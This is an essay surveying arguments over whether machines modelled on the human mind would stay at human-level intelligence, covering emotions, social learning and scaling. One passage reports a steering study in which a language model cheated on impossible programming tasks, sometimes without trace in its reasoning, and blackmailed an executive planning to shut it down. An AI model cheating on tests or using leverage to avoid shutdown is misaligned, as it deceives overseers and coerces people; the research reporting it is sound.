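Deutsch's argument is about what a mind could eventually understand, not how well it would perform a task with a deadline. He gives no reason to expect a machine modelled on the human mind to stay within the human range on such tasks, and he gives some reason to expect it to exceed that range. He believes that engineers could add speed and memory to a human mind and it would still be a person. If he is right, the claim that these machines would be limited to human levels rests on a false premise, namely that nobody can remove the limits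 of the human design without making the machine unlike a human mind.

In the conversation with Harris, he concedes that better programs could differ from us not only in speed and memory but also in the quality of their knowledge, and he counts creativity as a kind of knowledge. So a machine might be better than any person at having new ideas, provided people could follow those ideas afterwards.

Of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, Deutsch's argument would rule out only the mind that thinks in a way we could never match.

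The argument would be hard to refute by pointing to a machine's achievements, because Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for creating explanations and does not think a test can detect it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he holds that human thinking mainly consists of choosing one's motivations. By his definition, a machine could surpass everybody on every benchmark without thinking. The claim that human-like machines would be limited to human levels of intelligence is about performance, so such a machine would count against it if it were also human-like.

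### The same laws of thought

Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, come closer than Deutsch does to the claim that machines modelled on the human mind would be limited to human levels of intelligence. They believe a computer could follow the same laws of thought as a person, and expect its intelligence to be roughly at the human level, "neither higher nor lower".

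They use "laws of thought" to mean the general mechanisms by which a mind learns and reasons about any subject. They call these mechanisms the meta-level and regard them as mostly innate. Beliefs and skills, which come from experience, belong to the object level. Two people who grow up in different countries have different languages and trades but the same meta-level.

Their own system, NARS, shows what such laws might look like. It is designed on the assumption that a mind never has enough knowledge or computing time, so it treats no belief about the world as certain. Each belief has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which is the evidence so far as a share of what there will be after a fixed amount more comes in. If NARS has observed four robins, three of which flew, and the fixed amount is one observation, the belief that robins fly has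 a frequency of 3/4 and a confidence of 4/5. After 99 robins the confidence would be 99/100, and it can never reach 1.

NARS reasons by combining two beliefs that share a term. From "robins are birds" and "robins fly" it can conclude, with low confidence, that birds fly, and more evidence can raise that confidence. Because it cannot follow up everything, it works in short cycles. It picks a concept at random, favouring those with high priority, takes one step of reasoning about it, and adjusts the priorities according to how useful the step was.

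A machine that followed human laws of thought perfectly would still not behave like a human, because it would have a different body and a different history. Wang and colleagues compare this to the way fish and birds both have vision but see different things from us. The machine would therefore be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. For example, a system that has never tasted food is unlikely to be a great cook, however well it reasons.

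Deutsch also thinks there is only one way to create knowledge, but for different reasons. He regards thinking as a form of computation, and argues that all minds can understand the same things because any universal computer can run any program. Wang and colleagues call intelligence the "antithesis" of computation. They use "computation" for carrying out a known procedure with enough time and memory to finish it, and "intelligence" for coping without a known procedure or enough resources. Limited resources are therefore central to their account of the mind, whereas Deutsch treats them as a problem that technology can fix. Deutsch also claims an argument of principle, while Wang and colleagues offer a hypothesis that intelligence has an upper bound "not much higher than the human-level". They say they have seen no solid evidence for a fundamentally better mechanism.

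The lack of evidence for minds above ours is not surprising, since we are the only species known to have reached our level. Wang and colleagues are right that the existence of minds below ours does not prove that there could be minds above ours. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to build computers were already near the top of the scale. Deutsch's single jump would explain it, because a mind that can explain anything has no higher level to reach. Wang and colleagues cannot easily use that explanation, because they regard intelligence as a matter of degree.

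Wang and colleagues' definition of intelligence also makes the bound less restrictive than it sounds. They measure intelligence by how quickly a system's problem-solving ability grows, not by how great that ability is. Suppose a person and a machine both gain ten points of ability a year. After 50 years the person has gained 500 points, and after 500 years the machine has gained 5,000. The two are equally intelligent by this measure, although the machine can do far more. Wang and colleagues accept that an AGI could exceed people in total score, and that more computing power raises a system's problem-solving ability. If the same machine ran ten times as fast and had ten times as much to learn from, it might gain a hundred points a year. It would then be ten times as intelligent as the person by their measure, with no change in its laws of thought.

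## Would human-like emotions hold a machine's intelligence down?

A machine could reason as well as the best human mathematician and still prove few theorems because it was bored, afraid of failing or jealous of a rival. More generally, the limit claim's third premise is that human emotions are part of the human design and hold ability down.

### A cost is not yet a limit

The argument for a limit is that a machine with human emotions would misjudge things and waste effort in the same ways people do. Fear makes people refuse good bets, and boredom and fatigue make them stop before they finish. Pride keeps a scientist defending a theory after the evidence contradicts it, and attachment leads a manager to promote a friend over a better candidate.

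No well-known writer defends this argument in full, and its parts come mostly from people arguing for something else. According to *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), critics object that emotion modules use computing power without improving performance on the main task. In one experiment, a robot that apologised and gave emotional feedback took much longer over an assembly task than a neutral version, although people found it more personable. But that robot only displayed emotion, so the delay is not evidence that having emotions would slow a machine down. Scheutz, in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, supports building machines with emotions but concedes that they might develop emotional disorders, as people do.

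In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, John McCarthy (1995), one of the founders of AI, makes the best case that human-like emotions would make robots worse at their work. He concludes that engineers should leave these emotions out, but he does not conclude that robots would be limited to human-level intelligence.

Even if emotions impair thinking in all these ways, they wouldn't necessarily limit a machine to human levels of intelligence. Suppose emotions waste half of any mind's ability. A machine with ten times a person's underlying ability would still do ten times as much as the person, because both would lose half. Emotions would have to waste 95% of the machine's ability to hold it to the person's level. So anyone arguing that emotions impose a human-level limit has to show that they waste a larger share of a mind's ability as that ability grows. Whether they do depends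 on what role emotions play in thinking.

### Emotions as a side effect of having many motives

*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) traces emotions to interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something real or imagined fulfils or violates one motive, it can disturb what the mind is doing about another.

A robot nurse counting tablets can't give everything else its full attention, so it needs a mechanism that can interrupt the counting when it hears a patient fall. The mechanism has to be quick and simple, because careful judgement would use up the attention it is supposed to save. As a result, it will sometimes interrupt the counting for a dropped tray. If the patient is behind a locked door and the robot can do nothing, the same alarm may keep interrupting, and the robot would then be worried in a functional sense.

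In *Emotions*, an online post, Sloman (1990) credits the economist Herbert Simon with the key idea that an agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world it can't predict, needs mechanisms that can produce emotional states as a side effect. Feeling those emotions would require further mechanisms for self-monitoring. Nausea would also require a body like ours or a simulation of one, but a nearly disembodied intelligence could be excited about nearing a mathematical discovery and sad when it fell through. *Analysis of a model of emotions* lists other theorists, including the psychologists Nico Frijda and Keith Oatley, who think a machine with needs and limited power would have to be emotional to survive.

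If Sloman and Croucher are right, designers can't simply leave emotions out of an autonomous machine, so the drawbacks are hard to avoid. But that gives no reason to expect them to grow. The robot worries because its attention is limited. With more computing power, it could check what had fallen before it stopped counting, or do both at once, so false alarms would disrupt it less. The disruption might stay the same if the machine also took on more motives.

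### McCarthy's case for leaving them out

McCarthy disagreed with Sloman and Croucher. He thought that robots would need to know a great deal about their own mental states but that human-like emotions would not come automatically with intelligence.

McCarthy thought that people reason mostly with the ideas they are conscious of at the time, and that emotions affect which ideas those are. Anger brings to mind the other person's faults and ways to attack them. An angry person may reason correctly from those ideas and reach a conclusion they would reject if they also remembered the other person's kindnesses. McCarthy thought that chemicals in the brain control this process, and that we inherited it from simpler animals, for which it works well.

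A programmer could imitate fear by storing its level as a number and letting that number control what enters the robot's working memory. McCarthy says this would take special effort and would be a mistake. A robot that has to respond to danger can make that one of its goals and weigh it against the others, which a person who panics does not do.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an emotion. For Sloman and Croucher, an alarm that disturbs other work may be enough, while McCarthy means a mechanism that lets in whole classes of ideas at once. Both sides could be right, because a busy robot may need alarms without needing them to fill its memory with grievances. An AGI of some other design could then avoid the most harmful features of human emotion, but a faithful copy of the human mind would still have them.

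### Gros and the problem of choosing goals

The physicist Claudius Gros thinks an advanced machine without emotions would have no workable way to decide what to do. In *Emotional control* (2011), he argues that an agent can't choose its goals by calculating which actions would bring the most reward over its lifetime. It may be impossible to define such a reward for every situation, and the agent will always have too little information, time and computing power for the calculation. A parent playing chess with a child, for example, may want to win, or to lose without the child noticing, and being good at chess doesn't determine which of these goals to choose.

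He bases his account on how the brain changes its own settings. Neurons fire and their connections change quickly, while settings that change more slowly determine how strong a signal a neuron needs before it responds and how readily its connections change. Neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, adjust these settings. An ordinary neurotransmitter carries a signal from one neuron to the next, but neuromodulators spread through large regions and alter the behaviour of many neurons at once. They can make an animal focused and decisive, or curious and easily distracted.

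Most of this happens unconsciously. In the slides for *Transhuman intelligences will be hyperemotional*, Gros contrasts hunger with anger. Hunger makes an animal respond more strongly to food until it has eaten. Anger changes the body in ways a person notices, and the person can then think about the anger and control it. He also suggests that emotions have a preferred level, so an angry person tries different ways to become less angry and learns from whichever works.

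Gros (2021), in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, turns part of this into a simple model. An agent chooses between activities and afterwards classifies each experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. Its "character" is the mixture of these experiences that it prefers. It adjusts how often it does each activity until its experience matches its character as closely as possible. In this invented example, the first three rows give the agent's experience of each activity:

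| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Chess | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Online chat | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| **Character** | **50%** | **30%** | **20%** |

The agent matches its character exactly if it spends 40% of its turns on Go, 40% on chess and 20% on chat. For instance, the share of challenging experiences is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%. Anyone who wanted a Go champion would think it wasted most of its time. But the character is only a list of numbers, and if a designer changed it to 40% satisfaction, 60% challenge and no boredom, the same agent would play nothing but Go.

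Gros claims that the number of emotional states rises with cognitive ability across species. He cites evidence that flies show something like anxiety, that bumblebees behave as if they were optimistic, and that fish appraise their surroundings, but he finds it hard to imagine a fly feeling pride. The anterior insular cortex, which helps humans turn signals from the body into feelings, is fully developed only in higher apes. An animal with many options needs more moods to compare them than one that only sleeps and forages. He therefore expects superhuman machines to be "hyperemotional", meaning that their emotions would be more sophisticated, not more intense.

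The comparison across species is weak evidence that a machine would need emotions to choose goals. Scientists infer animals' emotions from their behaviour, so a species with more varied behaviour will seem to have more emotions. Related species also inherited much of the same chemistry, so a trend among them can't show that a machine has no other way to choose goals. Gros accepts that most commercial AI doesn't need to choose its own goals, because people give it tasks.

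If he is right, the third premise gets the relation between emotion and intelligence backwards, because a more able mind would need a richer set of emotions. He does expect motives, goals and self-reflection to become harder to keep stable as intelligence rises, which gives defenders of the limit claim one possible reason to think the drawbacks would grow. But he describes this as a challenge for whoever has to control advanced AI and does not suggest that it would stop the AI from exceeding human ability.

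### People whose emotions stopped guiding them

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The best-known of them, whom Damasio calls Elliot, had surgery to remove a brain tumour. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he could no longer manage his working life, and he lost his job, savings and marriage. Another patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for an appointment. The same man had driven calmly over a patch of ice after the driver ahead panicked, braked and skidded off the road.

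In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a test of this kind of decision-making, now called the Iowa gambling task. Players choose 100 cards from four decks. Every card from two of the decks pays $100, but occasional fines add up to $1,250 per ten cards, for a net loss of $250. Cards from the other two decks pay $50, but the fines come to only $250 per ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while the patients kept preferring the $100 decks.

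A 1997 study with ten healthy players and six patients also measured how much their skin sweated. The healthy players began to sweat before they reached for a losing deck, and started to avoid those decks before they could explain why. The patients never showed this reaction. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Damasio and his colleagues concluded that people need emotional signals from the body to make good decisions, and that knowledge alone may not be enough.

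Later experiments weakened that conclusion. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so their good choices didn't need an unconscious signal. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the losing decks start with a run of wins, so players have to give up an early preference. When they rearranged the cards so that losses came sooner, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble changing a learned preference, regardless of any damage to their emotions.

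Another experiment from 2005, by Baba Shiv, Bechara, Damasio and others, found that emotional reactions can also lose people money. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep a dollar or exchange it for a coin toss that returned $2.50 or nothing. The toss was worth $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to take it every time. Fifteen patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion took it in 84% of rounds, and healthy players in 58%. The patients finished with an average of $25.70, compared with $22.80 for the healthy players, mainly because the healthy players became cautious after losing.

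These small studies suggest that whether emotions help depends on the situation. Wariness after a loss helps if the deck is bad but hurts if the coin is fair. Neither result suggests that emotions impose a limit that rises or falls with intelligence.

### Changing emotion-like states in AI systems

Brain damage is a crude way to study emotions because it often affects other abilities too. In language models, researchers can make more selective changes. They look for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to an emotion, then use a technique called steering to strengthen or weaken it while the model works.

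In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity corresponding to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used them to steer its behaviour. To find the patterns, they had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions and averaged its activity for each emotion. They then gave it programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from desperation and about 70% when steered towards it. Suppressing calm had a similar effect. When steered towards desperation, the model sometimes cheated without any sign of emotion in its written reasoning.

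Extreme emotion also disrupted the model's planning. In a fictional scenario, it learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Moderate steering towards anger made it more likely to blackmail him. Stronger steering led it to tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that fear made a model turn down good bets. Models chose between options such as a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. Without an induced emotion, models that reason before answering usually chose the option with the higher average value. When a prompt told a model to be even mildly afraid, it never gambled. Steering its internal activity towards fear had a smaller and more human-like effect, since the model still gambled more often when the bet was better. Both methods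 also made its choices slightly less consistent.

These results support McCarthy's view of emotions, but Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found that a neutral state isn't always best. They steered a small model, Qwen3-8B, along three dimensions: pleasantness, arousal and sense of control. On logic, programming and mathematics, moderate states generally worked best and extreme ones worst. On tasks with several steps, a moderately increased sense of control raised the success rate by 28% relative to neutral, moderate arousal by 17%, and a slightly unpleasant state by 16%.

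As a check, the researchers changed randomly chosen features of the model instead, and its performance on a logic test varied 71% less, so the effects did not come just from disturbing the model. The gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, though, because they are the difference between the neutral setting and whichever setting did best.

Results also depend on how researchers induce the emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a model steered towards joy stayed fluent, while one steered towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that adding emotional wording to a question usually changes accuracy very little, although choosing the wording separately for each question gave more reliable gains.

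In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that these states are emotions even in a functional sense. When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act. In their view, Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, and these affect its answers as any other part of the context would. They would accept that a machine had emotions if its states produced lasting changes in attention, speed and motivation, even if it had no body or conscious feelings.

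One of Sun and colleagues' results comes close to such a change. Very high arousal tended to make their model stop reasoning too early, much as a frightened person decides too fast. But the researchers imposed that state, and nothing in the model's situation had provoked it, so the steering experiments are only indirect evidence about a machine with fully human emotions. They do show that an emotion-like setting can make the same model, with the same knowledge, perform better or worse.

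### Keeping curiosity and losing fatigue

A machine could have the same kinds of emotion as humans, but at different strengths. Its designers might keep curiosity and remove fatigue, just as the designer of Gros's agent could change its character without changing how it chooses games.

A machine that could work around the clock would get three times as much done as one that stopped after eight hours, even if its ideas were no better. Some fatigue may still be useful if it prompts a mind to switch to a better use of its time. Boredom is useful for a similar reason, and a machine without it might keep working indefinitely on a hopeless proof. Fear could be weaker in a machine with backups, which has less to lose from an accident. Designers may want to keep attachment for safety, since some researchers hope to make brain-like AGI safer by giving it human social instincts.

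Scheutz thinks only experiments can settle whether emotional mechanisms work better than the alternatives for a given task. He suggests comparing machines that have emotional mechanisms with machines that don't. Designers could use the same method to choose the strength of each emotion.

People already differ greatly in these settings. A woman whom researchers call S.M. lost both amygdalae, brain structures important for fear, to a rare disease. She shows almost no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films, but her mind is still human. Her fearlessness has put her in danger, because she tends not to avoid threatening people, and attackers have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint. Other people are unusually curious or need little rest. A machine could be as curious as the most curious person and as tireless as the most tireless, and both traits would still be human ones, even if nobody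 has ever had both.

If its designers went far beyond this, for example by removing every attachment and fear, the machine would become less human-like. It might still have a human architecture, but it would no longer have human motives. Someone who required both could fairly say that its achievements don't count against the claim that human-like machines are limited to human levels of intelligence. To exclude the curious and tireless machine as well, they would have to require average human settings, and by that standard many real people, probably including some of the most able, would not be human-like.

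## Would learning and living in society keep a machine at human level?

A machine that grew up alone, however curious and tireless, would have to invent counting and writing before it could start on physics. People skip that stage because they learn these things from others. Some writers conclude that intelligence belongs mostly to societies rather than to brains. If so, a human-like machine would get most of its ability from the society around it and might not surpass that society's other members.

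### Chollet's argument from civilisation

The AI researcher François Chollet, who later devised the ARC tests of unfamiliar puzzles, made this case in a 2017 essay arguing against an "intelligence explosion", the runaway growth in which each machine designs a better one. Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet, as quoted by Yudkowsky, writes that human intelligence is "largely externalized, contained not in our brain but in our civilization". Children who grow up in the wild never properly learn to speak, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. A better brain also seems to achieve little by itself, since most people with very high IQs don't solve famous problems. Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"*, a sympathetic commentary, repeats his example of the physicist Richard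 Feynman, who reported an IQ of 126, no higher than many mediocre scientists have.

Chollet drew two limits from this. The first is on what a single machine could do. He thought that even with a superhuman brain, an AI in a human body in today's world "would likely not develop greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human". This is stronger than the limit claim, because it would hold even if designers improved the brain. The second limit is on the pace of progress, and it would not keep a machine within the human range. Chollet accepted that civilisation might eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than any one person. But he thought that such a machine could not build a better AI by itself, just as a person cannot, so progress would remain a joint effort and would not speed up.

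Yudkowsky objects that human brains differ too little for people's lives to reveal what a much better brain could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. By Chollet's reasoning, the modest achievements of the cleverest chimpanzees would show that no human could walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky also thinks the children who grew up in the wild don't show how much of a person's intelligence comes from the company of others. Human children have nearly always had company, so evolution could let the brain's development depend on it, much as the visual cortex needs light in childhood to develop well.

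His main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. No person working alone could reinvent the game's strategy and then beat the masters, who inherit it from earlier players. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that tradition in three days without studying any human games. But practice can replace what society provides only where practice is easy to get. Go has fixed rules, so the program could generate all the experience it needed, whereas a machine can't find out which drugs work by playing against itself.

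In a later post, Chollet gives a different reason for expecting a limit. He calls intelligence a "conversion ratio", meaning roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill. He says this ratio has an upper bound, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. Towell quotes the post and mostly disputes it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. The Decoder reports a related comparison of skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

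Chollet's upper bound, like the one Wang and colleagues propose, limits how well a machine can learn, not how much it can eventually do. A perfect learner might need half as many rounds as a person to learn a new game, but it could then play a million rounds.

### Collins's argument from socialisation

The sociologist Harry Collins also regards human intelligence as "essentially collective", a phrase he used in an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) compares a person to a thermometer, because a person's fluency in a language depends on the society around them just as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it.

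Collins's two central claims in his 2018 book, *Artifictional Intelligence*, are that no computer will be fluent in a natural language and have full human-like intelligence unless it is fully embedded in human society, and that gradual progress with the techniques of the time will not achieve this (quoted in Conversational Leadership). *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes one of his tests, in which Google Translate translated the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" into another language and back. The phrase came back from Hindi intact, but from French it came back as "I plant with short leg". Many Hindi speakers talk about cricket, so the program had probably seen an equivalent phrase in Hindi. Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to talk like one, until they could not tell his answers from a colleague's.

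His argument implies that a machine would need a social life to reach human level, but it doesn't establish what a fully socialised machine could do.

Language models then became fluent without joining society, and Collins has conceded their fluency. In 2024 he argued that they lack a child's early socialisation. A child hears a few trusted people call things by the same names every time, and Collins speculates that this is how it learns what truth is. A language model starts with the internet, where every opinion is available. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books, but one apparently did not exist and two were altered versions of other people's titles. He doesn't think consciousness would solve the problem, because a newborn who could read but had only the internet to learn from would be just as lost. But he accepts that future models might understand speech and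 recognise objects well enough to have the equivalent of a childhood.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that the remaining gap is at the frontier of science, where experts share much of their knowledge by talking. For example, many early builders of one type of laser worked from circuit diagrams and stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, perhaps without knowing why, and nobody wrote the reason down until later.

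Because language models learn from what people write, Collins and Thorne conclude that the technology is "not going to exceed human understanding" and has reached PhD level only in searching the literature. Their conclusion already looks wrong for mathematics, where AI systems have since proved major open conjectures. Mathematicians write their proofs down, so a machine loses less by missing their conversations than by missing those of laboratory scientists. Models may not always miss those conversations, either. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and learning from their talk, though it would first need a general apprenticeship in physics.

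A machine that learned by living in society could still go beyond any person. Collins spent 45 years with one community of physicists, but copies of the same machine could join hundreds of communities and pool what they learned. The machine would then have an ordinary human training in every field at once.

### What groups do for people

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich describe a society as a "collective brain". *Small steps for mankind* summarises their view that an inventor is mainly a meeting point for ideas that used to be separate. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three influences on how inventive a society is: how large and well connected it is, how faithfully its members pass ideas on, and how much their ideas differ. No single member has to understand everything the society knows. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review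 of research on animals, people and machines, discusses cases in which each member holds part of the knowledge and only the group has all of it.

Mind Matters asks where the first culture came from if minds need culture to function. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a mathematical model in which brains and knowledge can grow together. Animals in the model do better by learning for themselves where others know little, and by copying where there is plenty to copy. A small stock of individual discoveries can therefore start the process without any earlier culture.

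Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a collective brain. In a 2013 experiment using a computer game, Maxime Derex and colleagues put players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. Players could then learn from others in their group. The larger groups were better at retaining the skill of making nets, and they improved the arrowhead more often.

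In 2014 Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues asked people to recreate a picture with unfamiliar software and then pass on advice to the next "generation". Some learners had one teacher from the previous generation and others had five. After ten generations, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one.

Having more teachers does not always help. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues ran a similar experiment with paper aeroplanes. The planes flew further over the generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when each person learned from two or four. People may copy less accurately when they have more to take in, which would be less of a problem for a machine with a larger working memory.

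Comparisons with apes suggest that people are specialised for learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%. The testers were human, which put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. The children also had more than two years of human upbringing, so the result doesn't show how much of their advantage was innate.

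### Why machines might form a more capable society

If a small child is barely ahead of a chimpanzee except in learning from others, then a species that was even better at learning from others might end up far ahead of us. Henrich's 2004 model of how skills survive shows what could make the difference. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short, but a few surpass the original by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

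β(0.577 + ln N) − α

N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how widely the copies scatter. The constant comes from the shape that Henrich assumes for the scatter. If β is 1 and α is 7, a group needs about 616 learners to stop the skill from declining. If α is halved to 3.5, about 19 are enough. This table gives the gain per generation for larger groups:

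| | 1,000 learners | 1,000,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Typical copy falls short by 7 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Typical copy as good as the original | 7.5 | 14.4 |

A thousand machines that could share a skill without loss would gain about as much per generation as a million people who lose some of it each time they pass it on. The machines' generations could also be much shorter, because a machine wouldn't need twenty years to grow up. The model is simple, and archaeologists dispute Henrich's use of it to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some tools after rising seas isolated them. But the features that help people do well in large groups would help machines more.

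Bostrom would call a society of machines a collective superintelligence only if its overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeded that of any existing cognitive system, including companies and research institutes as well as individual people. He expects such a society to be best at problems whose parts can be solved separately, such as designing a spacecraft, and less helpful with problems that need a single insight. If its members communicated closely enough, they might eventually count as one mind.

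Even if every machine were limited to human-level intelligence, that limit could therefore mislead us about what machines could do together. A billion artificial scientists could transform physics even if none were more able than a good human one.

### Do AI systems do better in groups?

Developers already combine AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as web search. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task. They tested nine models in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave the teams and the single agents roughly the same total computing.

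The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, single agents succeeded 35% of the time and teams with a coordinator 63%. One team member could study regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 57% of the time and teams between 17% and 35%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team might spend effort on messages assigning one member to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see.

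On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They were slightly worse at software engineering, and adding agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains less than half of the variation in performance.

Splitting a fixed computing budget among several agents is like having four people work two hours each instead of one person working eight. In a society of machines, new members would more often add computing than share a fixed amount. But extra agents can also make performance worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that teams of small models consistently got worse as the teams grew. With larger models, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose to a peak and then fell sharply, while accuracy fell less on tasks that mainly needed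 knowledge.

One agent can also do much of a team's work. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a single agent choosing from a library of skills replaced a team of specialists. It performed nearly as well as the team while using far fewer resources, until the library held too many easily confused skills.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) nevertheless expect advanced AI to be "plural" and "social". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language and writing, rather than from better brains. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, although the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. They see the same thing inside single models. When developers reward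 a model only for correct answers, its reasoning starts to take the form of a debate between several points of view, and encouraging this debate makes the model more accurate on hard problems. They imagine agents that split into copies to work on parts of a problem, let the copies split again, and then combine the results.

Evans and colleagues start from nearly the same premise as Chollet, that human intelligence is already collective, but they expect an explosion where he expected steady progress. They differ on whether machines belong to the society. If machines are only tools, progress depends on how fast people can work together. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) take a view close to this in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, although Evans was a co-author. If machines are members, the society can grow as fast as people can build computers. Either way, the social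 nature of intelligence doesn't hold a machine to human level, and only makes it less likely that one machine would get ahead of everything else.

### Rivalry, status and conformity

Human groups often waste their members' abilities. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with advice from four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that brains combine badly when they can communicate only by speech and writing, and he expects a unified machine to avoid much of the waste in human institutions. But Kasparov found the game extremely hard, so the crowd must have played far better than its average member would have alone.

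Rivalry leads scientists to hide results and duplicate one another's work. Copies of a machine that shared a goal would have little reason to do either, though machines with fully human motives might each want the credit. Rivalry is also useful, because rivals look for mistakes that friends overlook. Evans and colleagues call conflict "a resource" that agents could use when a problem needs it and stop using afterwards, though people find conflict much harder to stop.

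Status helps people decide whom to learn from. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that rejected their standard method. They chose not to study it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Filtering papers this way saves time for experts, who have far too much to read, but one of the physicists acknowledged the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". A machine that could check every paper would depend less on reputation, though it would still have to decide whom to trust where checking takes an expensive experiment.

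Misplaced trust could harm a society of machines. In *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, Ko and Jin (2026) imagine household objects with AI that try to help a bullied teenager. The objects could raise false alarms, wait for one another until nobody acts, or let a corrupted member spoil the judgement of the rest. This thought experiment provides no measurements, but it shows how individually capable machines can fail as a group.

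Conformity may limit machines more than it limits people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and they repeated that answer about a third of the time. Copies of one model can agree without such pressure because they start with the same knowledge and habits. Narayanan, a computer scientist, warns that ideas become more alike when every researcher uses the same or similar AI models, which could slow science even as each researcher gets more done. In Henrich's formula, a million copies that think of only a thousand different things count as a thousand learners.

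Faster communication can make this worse. In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six people search for a cure for an imaginary disease by combining ingredients. Groups in which everyone could always see everyone else's results tended to settle on one approach. Groups that were only partly connected kept several approaches alive, combined them later and found better cures. A society of machines that shared every discovery at once could also settle on one approach, but its designers could separate some of the machines for a while or train them on different material.

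## What would speed, copying and enlargement do to a human-like mind?

The strongest reply to the claim that human-like machines would be limited to human intelligence is that a machine's mind is software. Suppose engineers build a mind with a fully human design, including human emotions, and it is exactly as able as one good scientist. They can then run it faster, copy it, enlarge it and edit it, and each of these might take it beyond the human range.

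### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the best-known careful version of this reply. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

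1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Every step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine. "Soon" means within decades.

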